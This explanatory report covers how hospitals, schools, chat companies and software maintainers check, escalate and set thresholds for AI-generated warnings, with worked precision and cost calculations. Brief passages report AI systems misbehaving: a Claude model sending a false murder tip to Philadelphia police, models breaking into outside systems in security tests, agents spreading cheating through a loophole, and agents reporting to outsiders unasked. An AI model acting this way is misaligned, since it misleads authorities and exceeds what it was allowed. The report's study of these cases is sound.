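# How organizations verify and escalate alarming warnings from AI systems

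## What an AI-generated warning is and the steps it passes through

An AI-generated warning, or alert, is a message from an AI system that something harmful is happening or may happen. Hospitals get warnings about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Schools get them about objects on camera that look like guns. Companies that run chatbots get them about users who may be planning violence. People who maintain free software get them about flaws in their code.

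Where researchers have counted, false warnings usually outnumber true ones, and a true warning may look the same as a false one when it arrives. So organizations have a reviewer, such as a nurse, security guard or programmer, examine a warning before anyone acts on it. Verification means gathering further evidence on whether the warning is true. Someone may also escalate the warning, which means passing it to a person with more authority, expertise or power to act.

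### Four kinds of warning

A warning from an AI system can be a score, a flagged item, a written claim with evidence, or a report that an AI agent sends without being asked, and what a reviewer can check depends on which of these it is.

The simplest of these warnings is a score. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital software, supplies a model that gives every emergency or admitted patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score crosses a set threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version across 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta one of 37. A score of 30 would therefore trigger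 an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A nurse can't check the score itself but can check the patient by taking a pulse, asking questions or ordering a blood test.

When a system flags an item, the reviewer sees the content that triggered the flag. Education Week (2025) reported that VOLT, a company whose software scans school camera feeds, employs human validators who watch a few seconds before and after each flagged clip. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the reviewers who examine flagged ChatGPT conversations read the surrounding chat and look at the user's behavior over time. A person looking at a clip can often tell that a suspected gun is actually a phone. Intent is harder to judge because people write about violence in fiction, in history essays and in anger, and the flagged words may be the same in every case.

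A written claim presents an argument and evidence for it. An AI-written report of a software flaw may name the faulty component, the conditions that trigger the fault and the steps that lead to it. It may also include a reproducer, a test case that should make the fault appear on the reader's own machine. In principle, running a reproducer is better than looking at a clip, because the result doesn't depend on trusting the author. But this evidence can be wrong too. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that maintainers, the people in charge of a project's code, rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers and 5.1% of others. Reports that involved AI tended to be more complete than the rest but not necessarily more valid, so a report's completeness is poor evidence that the flaw exists.

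AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, can send reports that nobody requested. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition of such reports as attempts by a model to send information beyond the conversation, for example to a compliance office, a regulator or a journalist, without the user's instruction or confirmation. An agent can report on anyone it can observe, whether that is the company that made it, the person using it or another agent. *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, describes a Google DeepMind study that set 100 agents to work on mathematical problems. One agent found a loophole, and cheating spread through the group. About a quarter of the agents then acted against the cheating by checking the fake proofs, warning the others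 and complaining to the organizers. When that didn't work, some used the platform's tool for reporting software faults instead. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported that two hotlines opened in September 2026 for agents to report suspected misbehavior by other agents.

The recipient of an agent's report can check only what the agent attached, and may not know that the sender is a machine. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police website for information about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip read, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude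 AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A detective would have had nobody to contact and no indication that the sender was software that had never been in the area.

### From detection to review

A warning can pass through eight steps: detection, alert, triage, verification, decision, action, cancellation if the warning was false, and later review. In small organizations, one person handles several of these steps. It still helps to treat them separately, because each can fail in a different way.

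The software and the people who built and tuned it are responsible for detection. The typical error at this step is a miss, in which a real danger triggers no warning. For instance, Epic's sepsis model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count comes back. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases occurred before the model could give a reliable score.

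The alert is the delivery of the message, and whoever configured the system is responsible for it. Security Today (2026) lists questions that a school needs to answer about gun detection, including who must be told of a possible weapon, when, and whether a person looks at the video first. If nobody has settled these questions, the message goes to the wrong person or arrives through a channel that people watch for something else, such as when a complaint about cheating lands in a queue of software faults.

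Triage means sorting warnings by how soon and how thoroughly each needs examination. Front-line staff or an automatic filter usually does it. In software projects, Liu and colleagues count two activities as triage: asking the reporter for missing information and checking whether someone has already reported the same bug. At OpenAI, trained staff can dismiss a flagged chat, lower its priority or send it on for closer review. The typical error is to judge a warning by its appearance and give a true one low priority. Philadelphia police eventually found the false murder tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam label was right in that case, but a true tip from a witness who was afraid to leave a name might have been marked the same way.

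Reviewers verify the warnings, and who they are varies widely. VOLT uses its own validators, while Omnilert, which sells a gun-detection system, offers validators but lets schools monitor the alerts themselves. For sepsis, Wong and colleagues suggest a nurse's check at the bedside or a short team meeting. Reviewers go wrong by rushing the check or skipping it. Guy Bliesner, a school-safety analyst for the state of Idaho, said in SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that in many false alarms the data may not have had a proper review "before they decided to call out the cavalry". A subtler failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking.

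Someone with authority, such as a physician, a principal or the head of a safety team, makes the decision. A protocol may tie the choice to response levels, which are named steps that set whom staff must tell, how fast, and what they may do. One option is referral, which means escalating to an authority outside the organization, such as the police. OpenAI sends its more serious cases to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and notifies police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The typical error at this step is to deal with the organization's own problem without reducing the danger. For example, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of the attacker in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia months before the attack, but did not tell the police.

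Responders, who may be doctors, police officers, programmers or content moderators, are then responsible for acting on the warning. They can overreact to weak evidence or take the right action too late.

If the warning was false, someone has to call it off, normally whoever raised or verified it, and the cancellation has to reach everyone who received the warning. Often it reaches only some of them, as when police handcuffed a student at Kenwood High School near Baltimore over a bag of chips, although security staff had already cancelled the gun alert. The cancellation can also come late. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. If a detective had taken the tip seriously in July, he or she could have spent nearly twelve weeks on it before the correction came. The company wrote in *Investigating unintended model actions in our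 evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police criticized the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

A quality or safety team, or outside researchers, do the later review, which usually covers only the warnings the system issued. People whom OpenAI bans can appeal, and their appeals can reveal false alarms but not missed cases, because people the system missed have no ban to appeal. The sepsis study has a related limitation, since its definition counted only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics and so left out cases that nobody treated.

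To find misses, someone has to search the cases that raised no alarm. Anthropic did this after some of its models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search overlooked a batch of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and the batch contained a fourth incident.

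Slavkovik and colleagues sketch a similar chain for reports that an agent makes about the company that produced it. The report goes first to the company's compliance office. Above that office are an independent auditor and then a regulator, whom the agent may contact directly only in urgent cases. Screeners check whether the agent had privileged access to the material it disclosed, whether the report alleges serious wrongdoing, and whether it is coherent and consistent with the reliable evidence. If the report passes, investigators replace the sender's identity with a pseudonym and open a case. If it fails and breaks a duty of secrecy, they treat it as an unauthorized disclosure. The scheme excludes reports about users because Slavkovik and colleagues treat those as a question of when to break confidentiality. The Philadelphia tip would not have qualified either, because it was about a stranger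 and had no evidence behind it.

### The four outcomes and how to count them

Each case that a system examines ends in one of four ways. Suppose it examines 10,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Danger is real | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 true warnings | 320 false alarms | 400 |
| No warning | 20 misses | 9,580 correct silences | 9,600 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

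The base rate is the share of all cases in which the danger is real (1% in this example). Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that the system flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (320 of 9,900, or about 3%). Precision is the share of warnings that turn out to be true (80 of 400, or 20%). Precision is the rate a reviewer experiences, because she sees only the 400 cases that the system flags out of 10,000.

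A real danger also counts as a miss if the software warned about it but someone dismissed the warning. If reviewers dismiss 10 of the 80 true warnings, the organization has 30 misses, although the software's sensitivity is still 80%.

People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of warnings that are false. In the table, the first is about 3% and the second is 80%. Campus Security Today (2026) reported that false positives triggered only 0.005% of alerts from some gun-detection cameras, then restated this as one person in 2,000 wrongly flagged. One in 2,000 is 0.05%, which is ten times higher. The bigger problem is that the first number is a share of alerts and the second is a share of people. If 2,000 students walk past such a camera every morning and it wrongly flags one in 2,000, the school gets about one false alarm a day, and if no student brings a gun that year, every alert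 is false.

Precision also depends on what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the precision of Epic's model was 14.5% when counted by hospital stay, but about 4% when counted by individual prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

### Why high-stakes warnings are hard

The worst dangers tend to be rare, and rarity lowers precision even when the software is good. If the danger in the table were ten times rarer, with 10 real cases in 10,000 and the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the system would give 8 true warnings and about 323 false ones. Its precision would drop from 20% to a little over 2%. Sepsis is more common than this. Wong and colleagues found it in 3.3% of encounters, but at thresholds that caught 60% of cases, precision still ranged from only 13% to 26% across the four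 health systems. People who see mostly false warnings tend to respond less to the next one, a decline known as alert fatigue.

Some dangers are far rarer than sepsis. After learning of the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, far too many for people to read, so the company had Claude review them. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

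There is also little time to check a warning. The sepsis alerts that proved true came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system, and 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted on their own suspicion by ordering antibiotics or tests. That is enough time for a blood test. A validator who sees a possible gun has to make what VOLT's chief executive calls a "split-second decision", and has only seconds, so slower checks are no use.

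Finally, false alarms and misses harm different people, and the people who set the threshold for a warning are often not among them. A false sepsis alert takes up a busy nurse's time, but a patient may die if the system misses a case. Maintainers lose hours to a false report of a software flaw, while a missed flaw exposes everyone who runs the program. When a chat is flagged, a mistaken referral sends the police to an innocent user's home, and a mistaken dismissal leaves a third person in danger who doesn't know about the chat.

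School weapon detectors are a mild everyday case. Many districts report repeated false alarms on spiral notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles, according to Education Week (2026). Officials in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, tell students to hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through. School leaders could reduce false alarms by lowering the detectors' sensitivity, but that would raise the risk of letting a real weapon in.

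## Setting the threshold for ignoring, checking or acting on a warning

When school leaders make a weapon detector less sensitive so that it stops reacting to spiral notebooks, they raise its threshold. The machine measures the same things as before, but it takes stronger evidence to set off the alarm. Signal detection theory is the standard way to work out the benefits and drawbacks of such a change. The theory began with radar in World War II and later spread to medicine, engineering and forensic science, according to *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022).

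### One detector, many thresholds

Evidence of danger varies in strength, and some harmless cases show as much of it as some dangerous ones. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with the pressure inside the eye, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In its made-up numbers, normal eyes range from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so an eye that measures 25 could be either. Because of this overlap, no cutoff eliminates both missed diagnoses and false alarms. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some diseased eyes and alarm some healthy people. If she lowers the cutoff to 20, she'll catch more disease but alarm more healthy people.

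Lowering the threshold to catch more real cases can cause many more false alarms. Swets and colleagues give a hypothetical example from mammography. If radiologists order more tests whenever they put the probability of cancer above 5%, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cutoff to 2% might let them catch 95 cancers, but they would alarm 50 healthy women.

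The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Strict thresholds, which produce few warnings, true or false, are at the bottom left, and lenient ones are at the top right. Changing the threshold moves the detector to a different point on the same curve. A better detector has a higher curve, with more sensitivity at the same false-alarm rate.

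Researchers usually summarize a detector by the area under its ROC curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect detector. An area of 0.75 means that a randomly chosen dangerous case has a 75% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The area doesn't depend on the threshold or on how rare the danger is, so it is a poor guide to what reviewers will face.

Human reviewers have thresholds too, and an organization may not know what they are. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had 121 technicians look for cracks using ultrasound and 133 using electrical currents. According to Swets and colleagues, the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%, so a plane's chance of being grounded would have depended heavily on who inspected it.

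### Why a good detector of rare dangers is mostly wrong

Suppose a company's software scans 10 million chats, of which 100 contain a real threat of violence. It flags 90% of the real threats and only 0.1% of the harmless chats. Even with these low error rates, it produces 90 true warnings and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is 0.9%.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

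precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The same calculation is easier in odds. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, and it measures how many times more likely a flag is in a dangerous case than in a harmless one. Here it is 0.9/0.001, or 900. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by this ratio, so odds of about 1 to 100,000 rise to only about 9 to 1,000. For a flag to be right half the time, the ratio would have to be about 100,000. At the same sensitivity, that means about nine false alarms per million harmless chats.

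People who buy or approve a detector often don't see its precision at the threshold in use. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that major validation studies of the tools US courts use to judge whether a defendant awaiting trial is dangerous typically report the area under the curve, but rarely this precision. A detector can score well on the first measure and very badly on the second. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software for spotting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had a respectable area under the curve of 0.879. At a threshold chosen to catch 80% of attacks, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. If 0.1% of cases were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%.

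Precision also depends on how closely the harmless cases resemble attacks. When attacks made up 2% of cases, the same detector's precision was 11.7% with ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% when the harmless cases were all hard to tell from attacks. A chat service popular with crime novelists would probably have lower precision than one used mostly for algebra, even if both had the same software and the same number of violent users.

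How rare the target is can change which detector is the better choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of a single detector's alarms would be correct, compared with only 13% for a combination of several detectors, because the combination's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high.

One way to make a larger share of warnings correct is to check only where danger is more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through an example of a defense against impostors that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of honest interactions. Its precision, the share of interrupted interactions that are attacks, is 47.6% if one interaction in 100 is an attack, and 8.3% if one in 1,000 is. At the lower base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall tenfold to bring precision back to 47%. A bank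 might do better to run the check only before large transfers, where a larger share of callers are likely to be impostors.

The other option is to have a person review the flagged chats, where the base rate of real threats is 0.9% instead of 0.001%. Suppose the reviewer escalates 90% of the true warnings and 2% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true warnings and about 200 false ones, a precision of about 29%. But someone has to read 10,090 chats, and the reviewer dismisses nine real threats, which raises the number missed from 10 to 19.

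This calculation works only if the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's. They may not be, since a short story that fools the software may also fool a person, and seeing the flag may sway her. If she let through 20% of the false warnings, precision would be under 4%.

Even after two good tests, most positive results can be false. Swets and colleagues describe testing company employees, about 0.3% of whom have HIV. An employee who tested positive on both a screening test and a more conclusive confirmatory test had only a 13% probability of being infected.

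### When to act and when to check first

A precision of 29%, or even 0.9%, may be high enough to justify acting. It depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, with both costs in the same units. Acting costs F if there is no danger, so on average it costs (1 − p)F. Doing nothing costs M if the danger is real, so on average it costs pM. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to:

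act when p > F/(F + M)

If a miss does 1,000 units of harm and a false alarm does 10, the threshold for acting is a 10/1,010 chance that the warning is true, or just under 1%. So it can make sense to act on a warning that is 98% likely to be false.

To turn this into a setting on a detector, an organization also needs the base rate. In Scurich and colleagues' formula, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of at least F/M times the odds against danger. For the chats, that is 0.01 × 100,000, or 1,000. A flag's likelihood ratio is only 900, so if the company had to act on every flag or ignore them all, ignoring them would lead to a slightly smaller total loss, even though 90 of them are real.

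The company can also check a warning before deciding whether to act on it. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out when a doctor should order a test before deciding whether to treat a patient. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and follow the result in between.

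A version for warnings needs three more quantities. V is the cost of a check, s is the share of real dangers that the check confirms, and f is the share of false alarms that it wrongly confirms. An organization that checks every warning and acts on those that pass pays V each time. It also pays M when the check dismisses a real danger, and F when the check confirms a false one. The average cost is:

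V + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)fF

Checking beats ignoring when this is less than pM, and it beats acting at once when it is less than (1 − p)F. Solving each for p gives the range in which to check:

(V + fF)/(sM + fF) < p < ((1 − f)F − V)/((1 − s)M + (1 − f)F)

With M = 1,000, F = 10, V = 0.5, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the range in which checking is worthwhile runs from about 0.1% to about 8%. The range is wide because a check costs much less than either error. If the other values stay the same, the range disappears once a check costs about 8.4, nearly as much as a false alarm.

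The chat reviewer wrongly passes 2% of false alarms instead of 5%, so her range is slightly wider, from 0.08% to 8.5%. The flagged chats, at 0.9%, fall well inside it. Once she has passed a warning its probability is 29%, high enough to act without another check of the same quality. The totals for the 10,090 warnings are:

| Policy | Checks | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
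| Ignore every warning | 0 | 0 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Act on every warning | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Check, then act on those that pass | 5,045 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 16,045 |

The ten threats that the software never flagged would add 10,000 to every row.

These formulas depend on strong assumptions. The organization has to know p well enough to tell whether p is above or below a threshold. Total losses have to be the sum of the losses from each decision, so that the thousandth false alarm does no more damage than the first, which is doubtful when people stop responding to alarms. Reviewers have to be available whenever a warning arrives, and acting has to prevent the harm.

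Felder and Mayrhofer's *Threshold analysis* (2018) extends the medical version to treatments that sometimes fail. In the simple rule for acting, if action averts only a share e of the harm, the threshold becomes F/(F + eM). This affects the threshold for mild measures, such as the 24-hour pause in access that OpenAI has introduced for ChatGPT users who try to find images of child sexual abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A pause harms a wrongly flagged user much less than a call to the police would, which by itself would lower the threshold. But if one measure does a tenth as much harm to wrongly flagged users as another and also averts a tenth as much harm, the two have the same threshold.

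The formulas also treat a check as instantaneous. Suppose that when the danger is real, there is a chance h that the harm happens before the check is finished. The check then leads to a timely response in only s(1 − h) of real cases, and that figure replaces s in both formulas. With the other numbers unchanged:

| Chance that harm occurs during the check | Check first when p is between |
|---|---|
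| 0% | 0.11% and 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.14% and 3.1% |
| 50% | 0.22% and 1.6% |
| 90% | never |

The speed of the danger affects the upper threshold, between checking and acting, more than the lower one. A warning with a 5% chance of being true deserves a check if the danger is slow, as sepsis usually is compared with a gun, but it deserves immediate action if there is even a 20% chance of disaster during the check.

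When time is short, a quick, rough check can be better than a careful one. For example, if a warning has a 1% chance of being true and a careful check finishes too late half the time, checking carefully costs 6.5 on average. An instant check that confirms 80% of real dangers and wrongly confirms 20% of false alarms costs 4.5 on average, if both checks cost the same to run.

### Moving the threshold versus improving the detector

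An organization can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold or getting a better detector, but only a better detector can do so without adding misses. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the tradeoff from raising the threshold in systems that flag people after a certain number of suspicious matches. If the operator requires more matches, false alarms fall quickly at first, and the system still flags most real targets. Past a certain point, it misses more of them, and precision improves more slowly or levels off.

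Swets and colleagues compare three HIV blood tests from the 1980s that differed in their thresholds and in how well they could tell infected samples from clean ones. One test caught 95% of infected samples and wrongly flagged 17% of clean ones. Another caught 92% and wrongly flagged 5%. Both had an area under the curve of 0.97, so they differed mainly in where the manufacturers had set the threshold. The third test was a poorer detector, with an area of 0.92. It caught 79% and wrongly flagged 12%, which is worse than the second test on both counts.

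The manufacturers had chosen these thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm means discarding a pint. Nobody changed them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, or adjusted them for different populations, though the estimated infection rate ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If false alarms and missed infections were equally harmful, the likelihood ratio needed for a positive result should have ranged from about 3,000 for the donors to about 1 for the clinic visitors.

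In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated that on images its users upload, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Precision would rise from 10% to about 19%, and false alarms would fall from 900 to about 420. Raising the old tool's threshold until it flagged only 520 images would almost certainly have missed some of the 100 abusive ones. The estimate is therefore evidence that the new classifier is better at detecting abuse, at least on images from OpenAI's users.

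Other companies that tried the classifier reported figures that are hard to compare with this one. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, while invideo AI said one flagged case in four led to a ban. The companies have different users, the first figure covers only high-confidence flags, and a ban is a different outcome from a confirmed image. A third company therefore couldn't use either percentage to predict the precision it would get.

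A better detector can miss fewer real cases or raise fewer false alarms, depending on where the threshold is set. In one mammography study that Swets and colleagues describe, radiologists rated a fixed set of features in each image and then saw a computed probability of cancer. The improvement could be used either to catch 13 more of every 100 cancers or to raise 12 fewer false alarms per 100 healthy women. In OpenAI's comparison, nearly all of the gain appears as fewer false alarms. With a lower threshold, some of it could have gone toward finding more abuse.

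An overall sensitivity can also hide large differences between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images are typical, it misses abuse of Black children 2.5 to 4 times as often as abuse of children in those other groups. A lower threshold would catch more of these images but also cause more false alarms for everyone. Fixing the cause would take a better detector, probably trained on better data. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other developers of such classifiers don't publish comparable figures and nobody can tell whether theirs do better.

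### Finding out what the detector missed

OpenAI could calculate those figures because it tested the classifier on images whose contents were already known, which isn't the case in daily use. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that human experts review material only when a classifier flags it. That is understandable given the volume and the distress involved, but it means that the reviewers can measure precision but not sensitivity. If the software started missing half of the abusive images, the reviewers would only see fewer flagged images.

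Medicine has the same problem in a milder form. Swets and colleagues note that surgeons and pathologists mostly examine patients whose tests came back positive. The others are often judged healthy because they went years without symptoms. A chat company could similarly search its records after a violent attack to see whether the attacker had used its product, but this would find only the missed cases that ended in harm and came to light.

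A more direct method is to check a random sample of the cases that raised no warning. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, there were 80 true warnings and 9,600 cases that raised no warning. If nobody knows how many of those 9,600 were dangerous, reviewers can check a random quarter of them. If they find five real dangers, the estimate is 20 misses in total and a sensitivity of 80%. Because the estimate rests on only five finds, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 8 to 43 misses, which puts sensitivity between 65% and 91%.

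Simple random sampling works badly when the danger is very rare. The chat software missed 10 real threats among almost 10 million unflagged chats. If reviewers read 10,000 of these at random, they have a 99% chance of finding none. As a rule of thumb, when a random sample of n cases contains no danger, the true rate could be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a clean sample of 10,000 chats, there could still be as many as 3,000 missed threats, and the software's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 3% to nearly 100%. To show that there were no more than 10 misses, reviewers would have to read about 3 million chats.

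Reviewers can do better by sampling unevenly. If 50,000 chats scored just below the threshold, they could read one in ten of those and a much smaller share of the rest. Each threat they find near the threshold counts as ten, and each one they find elsewhere counts for more. This is efficient if most of the missed threats scored just below the threshold. But a threat in slang that the software doesn't recognize may get a very low score, so reviewers still need to read some of the low-scoring chats.

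Outsiders can sometimes do this too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated from a sample that Grok, Elon Musk's AI tool, had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The method is the same, although the Center wasn't testing a detector. It worked because the images were so common.

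Random checks also help against people who try to stay below the threshold. According to Scurich and colleagues, a low-risk score at the US Transportation Security Administration raises a passenger's chance of getting a fast lane but doesn't guarantee one, so an attacker can't count on it. If the agency recorded what it found when it searched low-risk passengers, it could also estimate how many threats its scores miss.

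### When the base rate and the cost of a miss are unknown

One objection is that nobody knows M or the base rate for the worst dangers. It is unclear how many wasted police visits would be as bad as a massacre or an AI system escaping control, or how often a company should expect something that has never happened on its platform.

An organization can set its threshold by fixing an acceptable error rate, but this still involves weighing missed threats against false alarms. Scurich and colleagues describe this option for airport screening. With a moderately informative risk score, an agency that let no more than 1% of riskier passengers into the fast lane would have to keep out about 90% of the low-risk ones. They call the balance between the two errors an "inherently subjective value judgment", and any threshold implies one. If action reliably works, an organization that calls the police only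 when it thinks a threat is at least 50% likely is treating a missed attack as no worse than a mistaken visit, a judgment few organizations would defend in writing.

Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that nobody can set a threshold from values alone, without information about the base rate, meaning how common the danger is. But rough information may be enough. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. In the chat example, the software's precision would be 0.09% if there were only 10 real threats in the 10 million chats, and 8.3% if there were 1,000. Both figures fall just inside the range in which the reviewer should check, so the company could be wrong about the base rate by a factor of ten in either direction and still be right to check.

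A rough estimate of M, the loss from a miss, can also be enough. If precision is 0.9% and the loss from a false alarm is 10, checking has the lowest expected loss whether M is 90 or 10,000. People who can't agree on an exact figure might still agree that a missed attack is between 9 and 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken intervention.

Even a record with no events limits how high the base rate could be. If a company had somehow established that 10 million past chats contained no real threat, the base rate could still be as high as three in 10 million. Precision would then be at most 0.03%, and at that level a miss would have to be about 290 times as bad as a false alarm for the warnings to be worth reading. The company needs to know only whether M is above or below that threshold, not its exact value. The limit on the base rate holds only if the future resembles the past, which is doubtful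 when the technology is changing or an attacker is adapting.

The objection is stronger when M, the cost of a miss, is very large. If M is 1 million and nothing else changes, the upper threshold drops to about 0.009%, and the company should act on all 10,090 warnings without checking any of them. Hardly any organization could do this. Swets and colleagues describe the same problem in inspecting airplane wings, where a missed crack may kill a planeload of people and a false alarm only costs money. Cracks are so rare that even moderate or strict thresholds tend to produce an unworkable number of false alarms, though the stakes seem to call for a very lenient one.

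In such cases the estimate of F, the harm from a false alarm, is probably wrong as well. Ten thousand needless evacuations do more than 10,000 times the harm of one, because people eventually stop leaving the building when the alarm sounds. Some responses to a catastrophic warning, such as a military strike, could also be catastrophes themselves. That brings the ratio of M, the harm from missing a real warning, to F back down and raises the threshold for acting.

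The quality of the check also matters more. The upper threshold falls so far because a reviewer who dismisses one real danger in ten is too unreliable when each miss costs a million. If she dismissed only one in 1,000, and still mistook 2% of false alarms for real dangers, the upper threshold would be about 0.92%. The flagged chats, at 0.89%, would fall below it, so they would again be worth checking before anyone acted.

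## What frequent false alarms do to the people who must respond

After weeks of false alarms, a reviewer may dismiss a larger share of real dangers. This is called alert fatigue, and it is the usual explanation for why doctors dismiss most of the drug-safety warnings on their screens. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier review that put the share dismissed at 49% to 96%. A high dismissal rate doesn't prove fatigue, though. If a patient has safely taken two drugs together for years, her doctor is probably right to dismiss a warning that they may interact.

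### Why people stop responding

People might stop responding to warnings because they have too much work, have learned that the warnings are usually wrong, or have seen the same message before. Each cause needs a different remedy. More staff would help with overwork, for example, but wouldn't make people trust a detector that is usually wrong.

Ancker and colleagues studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders for things such as vaccines and overdue tests, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

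Overall workload made no measurable difference, since clinicians who saw more patients accepted about as many reminders as those who saw fewer. But with each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. At that rate, a doctor who accepts one in five reminders when she gets three per visit would accept about one in ten if she got five.

About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five percentage points that this share rose. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once went on to dismiss 88% of its repeats. Fatigue may not explain this either, because a doctor with a good reason to dismiss a reminder in March often still has that reason in June. Ancker and colleagues could not check which dismissals were mistakes.

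Ancker and colleagues found little sign that a new alert loses its effect over time. Of six reminders introduced during the study, only one, for flu vaccines, had acceptance that peaked early and then fell, and many patients who came in late in the season had probably had the shot elsewhere. But they also cite an experiment in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

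Staff's own reports of fatigue are a less reliable measure. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance than those who got fewer than 10. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, however, some staff reported less fatigue from alerts they found useless. One explained that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A hospital survey could therefore find the least fatigue from alerts that staff ignore.

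### Responding to an alarm and trusting its silence

False alarms can also change what people do when no alarm sounds. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer separates two kinds of trust. Compliance is the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency to take no precautions while it is silent. A nurse complies when she goes to the bedside because of a sepsis alert, and she relies on the system when she skips an extra check on another patient because no alert has appeared.

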